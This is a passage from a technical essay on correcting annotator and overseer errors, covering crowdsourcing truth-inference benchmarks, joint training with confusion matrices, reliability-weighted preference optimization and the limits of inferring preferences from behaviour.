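| Music genres | 4.2 | 67 | 70.7% | 76.4% | 78.7% |
| Product matching | 3 | 142 | 89.7% | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| Weather tweets, 461 workers | 5.7 | 3.7 | 88.4% | 79.7% | 88.3% |
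| Weather tweets, 110 workers | 20 | 55 | 85.6% | 85.7% | 85.3% |
| Facts about public figures | 5 | 3,771 | 90.2% | 85.1% | 89.2% |

Dawid-Skene beat the majority vote on 14 of the 20 datasets, but some of its losses were heavy. EBCC also lost to it on six, though never by more than about one point, so its higher average comes largely from avoiding heavy losses. However, EBCC takes longer to run, and needed more than four hours on the largest dataset.

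### Newer and larger tests

EBCC lost its lead on a much larger dataset, NetEaseCrowd, which Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) released in *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*. The data come from the commercial labelling platform of the Chinese company NetEase. Over about six months, 2,413 workers answered almost a million questions with three options each, such as which of several pictured gestures differs most from the others. Each question has about six labels, and the average worker supplied nearly 2,500.

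The majority vote matched 92.7% of the reference answers, Dawid-Skene 94.8%, ZC 95.3% and EBCC 91.1%. ZC probably did well here, after failing on document relevance, because of the type of question. If the odd gesture out is equally likely to be picture A, B or C, workers have no reason to be better at recognising one answer than another, so a full confusion matrix adds little.

Workers' accuracy also changed over time and between kinds of task. In some batches, a worker's accuracy differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. When Wang and colleagues fitted the models to each batch separately, ZC's accuracy rose to 96.7%, Dawid-Skene's to 95.2% and EBCC's to 93.7%. Each fit used fewer labels per worker, but those labels were more relevant, and this platform had enough of them for accuracy to improve.

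Researchers still usually compare new methods with the old ones. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) compares its new models with the majority vote, Dawid-Skene and GLAD, among others. Researchers now also apply these methods to answers from AI systems, with less encouraging results. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree* (2026), AI agents answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Dawid-Skene recovered the right answer 50.0% of the time and the majority vote 62.4%. The paper's own method, which corrects for correlation between the agents, reached at least 71.3% without using any known answers.

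That correction did not help on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The majority vote scored 65.0%, and none of the methods tested beat it. Dawid-Skene scored 55.1%. A misconception that most of the agents share is close to the shared false belief described earlier, which no analysis of the votes can expose.

### When modelling pays

The number of labels per worker matters more than the size of the dataset. The weather tweets offer a nearly controlled comparison, because two crowds labelled the same 300 tweets. In the crowd of 461, workers gave fewer than four labels each on average, and Dawid-Skene scored almost nine points below the majority vote. In the crowd of 110, workers averaged 55 labels each, and Dawid-Skene no longer trailed. The crowds also differed in other ways, including the number of labels per tweet, but the result fits the earlier warning about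 estimating a five-by-five matrix from a handful of answers.

Even thousands of labels per worker may not be enough if some classes are rare. Workers who checked facts about public figures could answer "yes", "no" or "skip", and gave nearly 3,800 answers each. Dawid-Skene still lost five points, which fits the earlier finding that confusion matrices work less well when a class is rare. Majority votes were also already accurate for both these facts and the weather tweets, so a model could raise accuracy only slightly but could lower it a lot.

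Modelling helps more when the majority makes systematic mistakes that some annotators avoid, and the bird pictures are the clearest example in these datasets. Each picture had 39 labels, enough for most random errors to average out, yet the majority vote was wrong on 24% of the pictures. Dawid-Skene reduced the number of mistakes from 26 to 13. ZC did slightly worse than the majority vote, so estimating each annotator's overall accuracy did not help. As the earlier duck experiment found, some people count grebes or geese as ducks, and a confusion matrix can record that a particular person says "duck" too readily.

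Extra labels reduce the need for a model when mistakes are mostly random. On the company tweets, the accuracy of most methods rose by around 20 points as the number of labels per tweet went from 1 to 10, and hardly changed between 10 and 20. Zheng and colleagues suggest majority vote for anyone who has 20 or more labels per item and wants a simple method. That advice doesn't always hold, as the bird pictures show.

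Modelling also helps when some annotators are more competent than others. If all annotators are equally accurate and make each kind of mistake equally often, their votes should count equally, and if the classes are also equally common, the majority vote is already the best rule. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) gives broader conditions under which the majority vote produces the same labels as an ideal method that knows the true error rates. It also describes how to use estimates of those rates to certify that a real dataset meets the conditions.

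*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2016) describes an extreme case of uneven competence, in which a few experts are always right and everyone else flips a coin. The gap between the coin-flippers' right and wrong votes is typically about the square root of their number. If the number of experts grows more slowly than that gap, the majority vote becomes no better than guessing as the crowd grows. In a crowd of 100, for example, the majority would be wrong about 15% of the time with ten experts and about 34% of the time with four.

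For the same crowd, Gao and Zhou proved that a slightly modified Dawid-Skene algorithm, with one accuracy per annotator, has an error that shrinks exponentially as the number of experts grows. The algorithm can find the experts because they always agree with one another, while two coin-flippers have only a one-in-a-million chance of agreeing on 20 items in a row. The proof requires that there are far more items than annotators, that the classes are not equally common, and that the coin-flippers guess independently. Independence matters because annotators who copied one another would agree as perfectly as the experts do.

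### How good the reference answers are

All these scores depend on the reference answers, and some of those look unreliable, especially the ones for the adult-content ratings. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, all ten methods tested on these ratings scored between 35% and 37%, although the average worker was right 65% of the time. A majority vote can fall that far below the average worker, for instance if a few bad workers supply most of the labels, but this is unusual. Yang and colleagues used almost the same labels with 333 reference answers instead of 1,517, and their majority vote scored 76%. The reason for the gap is unclear, but a fault in the larger set of reference answers, or in how it was matched to the websites, would explain why every method did equally badly. The tie between Dawid-Skene and the majority vote in the adult-content row of the 2017 table is therefore weak evidence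 about either method.

The weather tweets raise a similar doubt. The majority vote matched the reference on 88.4% of them with fewer than six labels per tweet and on 85.6% with 20. Twenty labels should have removed more of the random error, so most of the remaining disagreement must come from systematic mistakes, real ambiguity in the tweets, or mistakes in the reference.

The reference answers in NetEaseCrowd are a more basic problem. The platform produced them by running truth-inference algorithms on the workers' labels and having expert supervisors check the results. Wang and colleagues then kept at most ten labels per question and tested similar algorithms on them. This test favours methods that resemble the platform's own. If the workers made a shared mistake that the supervisors missed, the test also counts that mistake as the right answer.

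Suppose the reference answers in the earlier example of 1,000 items came from the majority vote of 25 overseers. The majority vote of another 25 overseers of the same kind would match more than 99% of those answers, because both groups would approve almost all the subtly bad items. A method that labelled every item correctly would score only about 90%. Such a test can show that a model removes random error, but it penalises any model that corrects the errors overseers share.

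Reference answers from outside the crowd avoid this circularity, but only if the people who write them don't share the crowd's misunderstandings. Experts can settle whether a picture contains a duck, but they have a harder time judging the sentiment of a tweet, where the reference answer may just be another opinion.

### What an average leaves out

The averages rest on less evidence than the number of datasets suggests. In Yang and colleagues' study, Dawid-Skene beats the majority vote by an average of 1.2 points, and half of that lead comes from labelling 13 more bird photographs correctly. Some of the datasets also overlap. Three of the 20 contain labels for the same 2,040 items, and one set of weather tweets is a small part of another. Yang and colleagues found strong statistical evidence that EBCC beats the majority vote, and none that Dawid-Skene does, but their test treats the datasets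 as independent.

High overall accuracy can also hide many errors on an important kind of item. Dawid-Skene labelled 93.7% of the product pairs correctly but missed about a third of the true matches, which are the pairs that anyone using the results would want to find.

Another case in Gao and Zhou, which they credit to the computer scientist Nihar Shah, shows that an error model can make this problem worse. It has 100 annotators and 10,000 items, of which 100 are of a rare kind and the rest of a common kind. Half the annotators are right 80% of the time on the common kind and guess on the rare kind, and the other half do the reverse. Averaged over all the items, specialists in the common kind are right 79.7% of the time and specialists in the rare kind 50.3%.

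A model with one accuracy per annotator therefore gives a specialist in the common kind more than 100 times the weight of a specialist in the rare kind. The specialists in the common kind then decide the labels of the rare items, on which they are only guessing, and the model gets about half of those items wrong. Its overall accuracy is still about 99.5%. The majority vote gets nearly all the rare items right, because on average 65 of the 100 annotators give the correct answer. It mislabels only about five of the 10,000 items.

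Hiring more people of the same two types would not fix the model's errors. Gao and Zhou proved that, when there are enough items, there is at least a 30% chance that the model's total error amounts to an eighth or more of the rare items, while the majority vote's error rate falls exponentially as the crowd grows. A separate confusion matrix for each annotator would not solve the problem either, because both kinds of item have the same two labels. The model would have to learn which items are rare and who specialises in them. Scoring the rare items separately would reveal the failure, but only someone who already knew which items were rare could do that.

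## Training a classifier or preference model through an error model

The comparisons in the previous section scored labels, but people mostly collect labels to train a model. Developers can first use an error model to infer the labels and then train the learner on them as if they were correct, or they can fit the learner and the error model together.

Inferring the labels first takes little computation, and it lets someone read through them before training starts. The drawback is that the algorithm uses only the votes. If two workers label a photograph of a street "inside city" and hundreds of similar photographs are labelled "street", nothing in the votes on that photograph indicates a mistake. A learner that takes the photographs as input can detect the resemblance.

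Raykar and colleagues published an early joint method in 2010, for yes-or-no labels and a simple statistical classifier. Its only change to the Dawid-Skene algorithm, as Ibrahim and colleagues explain in their survey, is to use the classifier's prediction for each item instead of the overall class frequency when estimating the probabilities of the true labels. The algorithm then retrains the classifier on those probabilities and repeats.

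In the earlier example, B and C called an item good and A called it bad, where A's accuracy was 0.9 and theirs was 0.7. Based on the votes alone, A had a 0.62 probability of being right. If the learner has seen many similar items and, before counting the votes, estimates a 0.8 probability that this one is good, the probability that A is right drops to 0.29.

The learner in effect becomes another annotator, but not an independent one, because it learned from A, B and C. If all three mislabel a certain kind of item, the learner probably will too, and its extra vote will make the shared mistake look more certain.

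This alternation also works poorly with neural networks. Chu and colleagues point out that it retrains the network in every round, and that its result depends heavily on the starting point when each annotator has labelled only a small part of the data. Most newer methods train everything in a single run.

### Passing the prediction through the confusion matrix

Forward correction makes the single run possible. Ordinary training compares the learner's prediction about an item directly with the annotator's label. Forward correction first uses the confusion matrix to convert that prediction into a prediction of the annotator's label, then compares the result with the label the annotator gave.

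Suppose annotators call bad items good 40% of the time and good items bad 10% of the time. If the learner gives an item a probability *p* of being good, the probability that an annotator will call it good is

0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.5*p*.

The training penalty is minus the logarithm of 0.4 + 0.5*p* when the annotator says "good", and minus the logarithm of 0.6 − 0.5*p* when the annotator says "bad". If annotators call items of a recognisable kind good 55% of the time, the average penalty is lowest where 0.4 + 0.5*p* equals 0.55, which is at *p* = 0.3. Ordinary training would have given *p* = 0.55, and these items would have been classified as good. After training, the developers discard the matrix and keep the learner that outputs *p*.

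The correction also changes how strongly a single label affects the learner. Suppose the learner assigns a 99% probability to an item being bad, and an annotator calls it good. In ordinary training, the slope of the penalty at that point is 1/0.01, or 100, so the label has a very large effect. With the correction, the slope is 0.5/0.405, or about 1.2, because the error model assumes that annotators pass 40% of bad items.

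All of this relies on having the right matrix. Here is what the learner would conclude from the same 55% under different beliefs about how often annotators pass bad items:

| Assumed rate of passing bad items | Inferred probability that the item is good |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 40% (correct) | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.13 |

Someone who took the 40% for 20% would end up with a coin toss on items that are bad 70% of the time.

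In general, if annotators call a share *s* of the items good, pass bad items at a rate *b* and reject good ones at a rate *g*, then

*p* = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *g* − *b*).

The correction divides chance errors in *s* by the denominator. In the example the denominator is 0.5, so a two-point error in the measured share becomes a four-point error in *p*. If annotators passed 70% of bad items, the denominator would be 0.2 and the same error would become ten points. If *g* and *b* add up to 1, annotators pass good and bad items at the same rate, and no correction can recover *p*.

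A matrix with the correct average error rates can also be wrong for the items that matter. In the example of 1,000 items, the correct average rates give the subtly bad ones a 71% chance of being good, which is not much better than the 75% from using anchor points.

### One extra layer for each annotator

With several annotators, each needs their own matrix. Rodrigues and Pereira's *Deep learning from crowds* (2017) does this by adding a "crowd layer" to the end of a neural network. For each annotator who labelled an item, a separate set of weights turns the network's prediction into a prediction of that annotator's label. The usual training algorithm adjusts the network and all these weights together. The method also works when annotators give numerical ratings or mark names in a text. Rodrigues and Pereira found that it beat methods that combine the labels before training.

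The weights in their crowd layer are unrestricted numbers. Later versions require them to form confusion matrices, with probabilities that add up to 1. CoNAL, the model with a confusion matrix that everyone shares, is also a network of this type, with one extra layer for the shared mistakes.

Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023) proved in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* that these methods can work without the assumption that annotators err independently, which many researchers used to derive them. The penalty scores each label separately instead of multiplying the probabilities of different annotators' votes, so it doesn't count a copied answer as confirmation.

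The earlier copying example shows how this helps. Two annotators always gave the same answer and were right 70% of the time, a third was right 90% of the time, and the Dawid-Skene model estimated that the pair made no errors. Suppose a learner can distinguish good-looking items from bad-looking ones, and an item's looks reliably indicate whether it is good. If the pair were infallible, 70% of the good-looking items and 30% of the bad-looking ones would be good, and no annotator's labels could separate the two groups more sharply than that. But the third annotator labels 90% of the good-looking items and 10% of the bad-looking ones as good, so the pair can't be infallible.

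A network large enough to memorise its training items would lose this protection. It could memorise the pair's answer to each item, which would predict two of every three labels perfectly and fit the data better than the truth does. Guarding against overfitting therefore matters even more in joint training than in ordinary training.

Ibrahim and colleagues' proof requires enough labels, a network that can closely represent the correct classifier, and something close to a specialist and an anchor point for each class. It also requires each annotator's matrix to be the same for every item. So the method can handle annotators who copy one another, but the proof doesn't cover items that mislead everybody.

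### When the learner and the matrix trade errors

Joint training most often fails because the same labels fit more than one way of dividing the mistakes between the learner and the matrix, which is the ambiguity described earlier for data with one label per item.

Suppose annotators call sound-looking items good 90% of the time and flawed-looking ones 40% of the time. All three rows of this table predict those labels equally well:

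| Good items rejected | Bad items passed | Learner on sound-looking items | Learner on flawed-looking items | Sum of the matrix's diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.93 | 0.27 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 |

The top row, in which the learner imitates the annotators, is also where training tends to start. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, the crowd layer and several other methods began with matrices that describe perfect annotators. This is a sensible way to attach the right names to the classes, but the matrix then has to move away from a solution that already fits.

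Tanno and colleagues, in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (2019), add the trace of each annotator's estimated confusion matrix to the training penalty. The trace is the sum of the diagonal, which holds the rates at which the annotator answers correctly, so a smaller trace means more annotator error. Among explanations that fit the labels equally well, minimising the penalty then selects the one that attributes the most confusion to the annotators. They proved that this recovers the true matrices if the annotators' average matrix has its largest entries on the diagonal and the frequencies of their labels are known exactly.

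Volume regularization, which Ibrahim and colleagues introduced, selects the same row by spreading the learner's predictions as far apart as possible. With two classes and two kinds of item, the "volume" is the gap between the two predictions, which is 0.50 in the top row, 0.67 in the middle row and 1.00 in the bottom row.

The bottom row isn't always right. *Learning Confident Classifiers in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) notes that trace regularization assumes an item's features determine its true label. Suppose annotators never erred, and 10% of the sound-looking items had real flaws that the annotators noticed but the learner couldn't see. The top row would then be correct, but trace regularization would treat the annotators' warnings as mistakes and make the learner certain that every sound-looking item was good.

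Ibrahim and colleagues also propose spreading out the annotators' matrices instead of the learner's predictions. With a single annotator, this picks the top row, the opposite of what the trace does. It makes sense when there are many annotators and some are specialists, because the clearest evidence then comes from the annotators rather than the items. As a rule of thumb, they recommend spreading out the predictions when there are many items, and the matrices when there are many annotators and relatively few items.

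Joint training without any such preference can do worse than ignoring errors. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, five deliberately undertrained programs each labelled about a tenth of 10,000 handwritten digits. A classifier trained on the majority vote was right 83.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for joint training without regularization and 53.1% for the crowd layer. With trace regularization, accuracy was 64.5%, and spreading the predictions raised it to 87.2%.

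### Accuracy on human labels

Results were more favourable with labels from people. Ibrahim and colleagues trained classifiers on the LabelMe photographs and the music clips. The CIFAR-10N figures below come from their survey. CIFAR-10N, introduced in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), consists of the CIFAR-10 training photographs with new labels from Mechanical Turk workers. All figures are percentages of test items classified correctly.

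| Method | LabelMe | Music | CIFAR-10N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, then training | 79.6 | 63.4 | – |
| Dawid-Skene, then training | 78.3 | 64.7 | – |
| Crowd layer | 81.4 | 65.5 | 87.4 |
| Trace regularization | 80.9 | 66.4 | 86.6 |
| CoNAL | 81.7 | 60.9 | – |
| MBEM (joint training based on EM) | 80.1 | 69.0 | – |
| Max-MIG | 85.0 | 64.3 | 90.1 |
| Volume regularization of predictions | 85.9 | 67.1 | 87.2 |
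| Volume regularization of matrices | 81.6 | 66.5 | 86.4 |
| Outlier method | – | – | 92.1 |

On LabelMe, every joint method beat training on the majority vote, by between half a point and six points. On the music clips, every joint method except CoNAL beat it. The music test set has only 300 clips, so volume regularization's 3.7-point lead there is a difference of 11 clips. Its 6.3-point lead on LabelMe, which has 1,188 test photographs, is a difference of about 75 photographs and is much less likely to be due to chance.

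In the survey's comparison on CIFAR-10N, the best-performing joint method is Nguyen and colleagues' method for outliers, which allows annotators to depart from their usual confusion matrix on a minority of items. The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on the majority vote, so it doesn't show how much the joint methods improve on that baseline.

Dawid-Skene's poor result on LabelMe fits the earlier warning about scarce labels. With 59 workers and eight classes, the model must estimate 3,304 numbers from about 2,550 labels. The joint methods must estimate just as many matrix entries, plus a network's weights, but they did better because they also use the photographs, which link each label to the labels on similar pictures.

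A simulation by Ibrahim and colleagues shows how much the photographs themselves can help in estimating annotators' errors. Five simulated annotators labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, with about one label per photograph. One annotator was nearly always right and the other four guessed. Training on the majority vote gave an accuracy of 51.0% and training on Dawid-Skene's labels gave 52.0%, while the joint methods reached between 81% and 85%. Even with more votes, the labels alone could not have identified the accurate annotator, who agreed with the others only by chance, just as the guessers did. The photographs help because the accurate annotator's labels are the only ones that a network can learn to predict from them.

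Small differences between joint methods may not be reliable, because results for the same method vary between papers. Chu and colleagues reported considerable improvements from CoNAL on both LabelMe and the music clips, but in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests it did worse than the majority vote on the music clips. Trace regularization scores 80.9% on LabelMe in the table above and 82.8% in the survey, a gap about as large as the differences between several of the methods.

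Some of this comes from how researchers choose settings such as the learning rate and the strength of regularization. *crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 earlier studies and found that none had systematically tuned its methods using only crowd labels. Some used default settings, and others, including Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu, tuned theirs on a validation set with true labels. For LabelMe, that set had 500 photographs, half as many as the crowd had labelled for training. A project with that many trusted labels might prefer to train on them.

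The choice of settings can change how the methods rank. On a set of news articles, Herde and colleagues found that the crowd layer ranked first with default settings and fifth after tuning, while another method rose from ninth to first. They then compared 13 methods on 35 versions of five datasets. Training on the majority vote consistently ranked worst, however they chose the settings. Volume regularization of predictions and the outlier method were among the few that ranked well throughout. However, the 35 versions share five datasets, so they are not independent tests. Many were also built to keep each item's worst labels, which makes majority voting look worse than it would on ordinary data.

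Herde and colleagues also tried choosing settings without true labels. They scored each candidate by how well it predicted individual workers' labels, or by how often it agreed with a majority vote that gave more weight to reliable workers. Averaging the rankings from several such scores worked nearly as well as using the true labels. The method is promising for datasets where mistakes are mostly random. But where workers share a mistake, a learner that repeats it gets higher scores on all of these measures, just as the held-back overseer labels in the first section favoured the flawed learner.

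### Preference data

An error model can link a reward model's output to an annotator's choice in the same way. Suppose annotators report the wrong preference 20% of the time, whichever reply is better. If the reward model gives reply 1 a probability *p* of being better, annotators will choose it with probability 0.2 + 0.6*p*. If they choose it 65% of the time, *p* is 0.75. In the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.1 between the replies, compared with 0.6 without the correction.

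This correction widens the gap between the two replies but never changes which one is ahead, because the error rate is the same in both directions. The model can overturn the majority only if some annotators are more reliable than others, or if the error rate depends on the replies, as it would if evaluators shared a preference for long answers.

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) relies on differences between annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an addition to methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a chatbot on pairs of replies, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. It normally treats a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one.

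RGPO infers the true labels before training. It turns each annotator's judgment into a vote for one reply, for the other, or for a tie, and fits the Dawid-Skene model with a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator. It drops comparisons whose most probable true label is a tie. For the rest, it trains on the inferred winner and gives more weight to comparisons where reliable annotators agree.

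The weighting is mild. For five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split gets 0.51, so no comparison counts for less than about half of any other. Huang and colleagues also tried a harsher version, in which the same split would get a weight of 0.03, but it did no better than ordinary DPO.

They tested RGPO on two sets of human comparisons of chatbot replies, MultiPref (10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators) and part of HelpSteer2 (11,824 comparisons). Each score below is the percentage of prompts on which the trained model's answer beat an older GPT-4 model's. The benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, adjusts "length-controlled" scores for judges' preference for long answers.

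| Model and data | Measure | DPO | DPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 35.55 | 38.30 |
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | Arena-Hard | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 50.82 | 51.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref | Arena-Hard | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 28.78 | 31.82 |
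| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | Arena-Hard | 35.0 | 36.7 |

RGPO raised the score in 32 of 36 cases, which spanned two models, two datasets, three training methods and three measures. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant. All four losses were small and occurred on Qwen, the stronger of the two models. The largest gains came with a training method called SimPO, where adding RGPO raised Qwen's length-controlled score on MultiPref from 73.09 to 80.05.

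Some of RGPO's gains on HelpSteer2 only reduced the damage done by preference training. Llama scored 36.9 on Arena-Hard before any preference training, which was higher than its score after training on HelpSteer2 with either DPO or SimPO, even with RGPO added. DPO lowered the score to 35.0, and adding RGPO brought it back to 36.7. SimPO lowered it to 6.1, and adding RGPO raised it only to 26.1.

It is also hard to tell whether RGPO helps by inferring better labels or by discarding hard cases. On MultiPref, 12% of the comparisons are ties when the votes are weighted equally, and 29% are ties under RGPO. Huang and colleagues removed ties in both cases, so they trained RGPO on about 7,400 comparisons and ordinary DPO on about 9,200. On HelpSteer2, the share of ties rose from 12% to 32%. The Dawid-Skene model infers whatever hidden label best explains the votes, so it may have used "tie" as the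 label for comparisons that people disagree on.

Huang and colleagues checked this by removing the comparisons that MultiPref's annotators had said they were least confident about. That alone raised Llama's Arena-Hard score from 43.7 to 45.2, about half of RGPO's gain, but it produced only a fifth of the gain on the length-controlled measure. They conclude that RGPO does more than filter. A sharper test would train ordinary DPO on the comparisons that RGPO keeps, with the equal-weight winners as labels. If its scores matched those of RGPO run without weighting, the inferred labels would have helped only by determining which comparisons to drop.

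HelpSteer2 also doesn't record which annotator gave each judgment. Huang and colleagues used each judgment's position in the list as a stand-in, so "annotator 3" is whoever was listed third. Estimated reliability ranges from 0.48 to 0.70 across the six positions, and some positions have higher scores than others. But the way the dataset orders its judgments could also produce these differences, and a confusion matrix fitted to a position doesn't describe an actual person. MultiPref does identify its annotators, but those who looked least reliable had judged very few comparisons.

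Finally, both benchmarks use AI judges, which have their own biases. Neither dataset comes with trusted answers, so a higher win rate shows that the judge preferred the new answers but can't show that RGPO recovered what the human annotators should have said. Both models are also small by current standards, and Huang and colleagues say the method still needs testing on larger ones.

### Disagreement that is not error

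RGPO scores annotators by how well they match a hidden true preference. The algorithm can only treat this preference as the correct answer, although Huang and colleagues write that it "is not intended to force a single objectively correct answer". An annotator who consistently likes short replies will therefore look unreliable if most of the others like long ones.

Whether that is a fault depends on why we ask people. Sometimes we want evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, such as whether a program has a security hole, and a reviewer who misses the hole is wrong. In other cases the annotators are the authority. If the question is whether a joke offends the people it is about, their answers settle it, and outvoting them only changes the question. Ibrahim and colleagues' survey lists medical diagnosis, sentiment and artistic evaluation as areas where a well-defined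 true label may not exist. Diagnosis seems out of place in that list, since a patient usually does or doesn't have the disease, even when doctors can't agree.

An error model that treats an annotator's legitimate judgement as error will also underweight that annotator's labels on undisputed items. Suppose ten annotators sort remarks into harmful and harmless. Each mislabels 5% of remarks at random, and they otherwise agree, except that three of them consider a certain kind of joke harmful and the other seven don't. The model adopts the majority view. If these jokes make up a fifth of the remarks it classes as harmless, it will estimate that the three call harmless remarks harmful 23% of the time. On any other subject, a "harmful" label from one of the three should multiply the odds of harm by 19, but the model will multiply them by only about 4.

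Asking annotators the same question twice can separate slips from stable judgments, because someone who slipped will usually give a different answer the second time. It can't separate stable mistakes from legitimate views, since people will repeat both. Someone has to decide which questions have answers that annotators can get wrong.

Treating every answer as a sincere view would be the opposite mistake, because people sometimes answer without holding a real preference. According to a 2026 paper on such "non-genuine" preferences, filtering them out flipped 18.6% of the majority's classifications of harm. At that rate, choosing whose answers to count matters more than most of the differences between algorithms described above.

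Joint training is a practical way to keep the views that an error model would otherwise correct. A network with a crowd layer predicts how each annotator would label an item, and developers normally discard those predictions after training. The predictions are worth keeping when the annotators are authorities on the question. A developer could then report how opinion divides, or give more weight to the people a remark is about, although data cannot determine how much weight they should have.

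Many preference datasets make this harder by asking for both kinds of judgment in one question. For example, "Which reply is more helpful?" covers both whether the code runs, which annotators can get wrong, and whether the tone is too formal, which they mostly can't. A project that asked about code and tone separately could apply an error model only to the answers about code.

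## Modelling bias and mistaken beliefs in overseers

The error models described so far treat a judgment as an imperfect report of a true label. Overseers can make other kinds of mistakes when they judge whole pieces of behaviour, such as a long answer or everything an AI agent did while repairing a program. They may reward something that has no value or misunderstand what the AI did. To correct for either mistake, a modeller has to separate what overseers want from how they misjudge it.

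### Length as quality or as bias

Suppose overseers compare a chatbot's replies, and their choices depend on how good the replies are and how long they are. If reply 1 is better by *q*, leaving length aside, and longer by *L* hundred words, they choose it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(*q* + *bL*))).

When *b* is 0.25, a reply that is 200 words longer and otherwise equal wins 62% of the time. Length may be worthless and overseers biased towards it. Or longer replies may serve users better, with every hundred words adding 0.25 to a reply's quality, and overseers may have no bias. Any division of the 0.25 between quality and bias predicts the same probability for every comparison, so further comparisons would only measure *b* more precisely.

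The explanation matters when a model learns from these choices. Suppose one reply is 200 words longer than another but worse by 0.4 in other respects. The shorter reply is better by 0.4 if length is a bias, but the longer one is better by 0.1 if length is part of quality.

Comparing overseers doesn't show which value of *b* is right. If their values range from 0.1 to 0.4, the right value could be zero, which would make everyone biased to some degree, or 0.25, which would mean some people favour length too much and others too little. The consistency parameter from preference models doesn't help either, because it only controls how random their choices are.

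Experiments can separate length from the things that usually accompany it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite replies to strengthen one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while leaving the rest about the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disliked the stronger versions, though they mostly preferred lists. The average correlation between a feature's strength and people's choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons.

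A reward model can appear to have learned a human bias that people hardly show when researchers isolate the feature. But the experiment measures only how much padding affects people's choices. Calling that effect a mistake takes a further judgment, which Bharadwaj and colleagues made when they retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the version with more padding, jargon or similar features always counted as worse. The retraining reduced the models' rate of disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%.

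### What complete knowledge of behaviour leaves open

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the general difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). The "easy" problem is to work out a reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given a table of what they would do after any possible sequence of observations and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. It is easy only in that it requires no data collection and sets no limits on computation, and Christiano considered it wide open.

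Even a perfect model of a person's behaviour only lets an AI imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the AI needs to know which parts of the behaviour to discard, and only a model of the person's errors provides that information. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Simple error models may be good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people act more or less rationally, but Christiano doubts that they would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

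Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this difficulty as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases, and it turns the reward function into behaviour, which is all that an observer sees.

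Suppose an overseer always chooses the more secure of two programs. They may value security and choose well, value insecurity and always choose the option they value less, or value nothing and choose secure programs out of habit. All three accounts predict every choice correctly. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that behaviour.

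Scientists usually deal with such a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and argue as follows:

1. Any correct pair of planner and reward function produces the behaviour, so a program for the pair needs only a few extra lines to become a program for the behaviour. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
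2. A few lines also turn a program for the behaviour into one of the absurd pairs, for example by adding a reward of zero for everything. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back takes very little code. The true pair and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.
4. The pair that we would consider reasonable is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to say how strong each human bias is and when it operates.

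### How much the argument proves

The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language. In a language where a single symbol stood for the true pair, the true pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic steps, such as reversing a sign, take little code. That seems fair, since anyone who designed a language with that symbol would already have to know the true pair.

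Step 4 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is rational, so behaviour alone probably doesn't determine the reasonable pair. The argument depends little on this step. If it were false, the reasonable pair would be only as simple as the absurd ones, and the opposite pair would be as simple as the true one either way.

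The reversed signs resemble the swapped class names in the Dawid-Skene model, which modellers resolve by assuming that most annotators do better than chance. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They concern what people value or what counts as rational, and can't be inferred from observation alone. People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

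The absurd pairs are easy to rule out, because nobody believes that overseers consistently choose what they hate. Assuming that people are close to rational removes the pair with reversed signs, but it also favours the view that length is part of quality, since on that view overseers make no mistake. An assumption weak enough for everyone to accept may therefore not settle harder cases, such as whether favouring length is a mistake.

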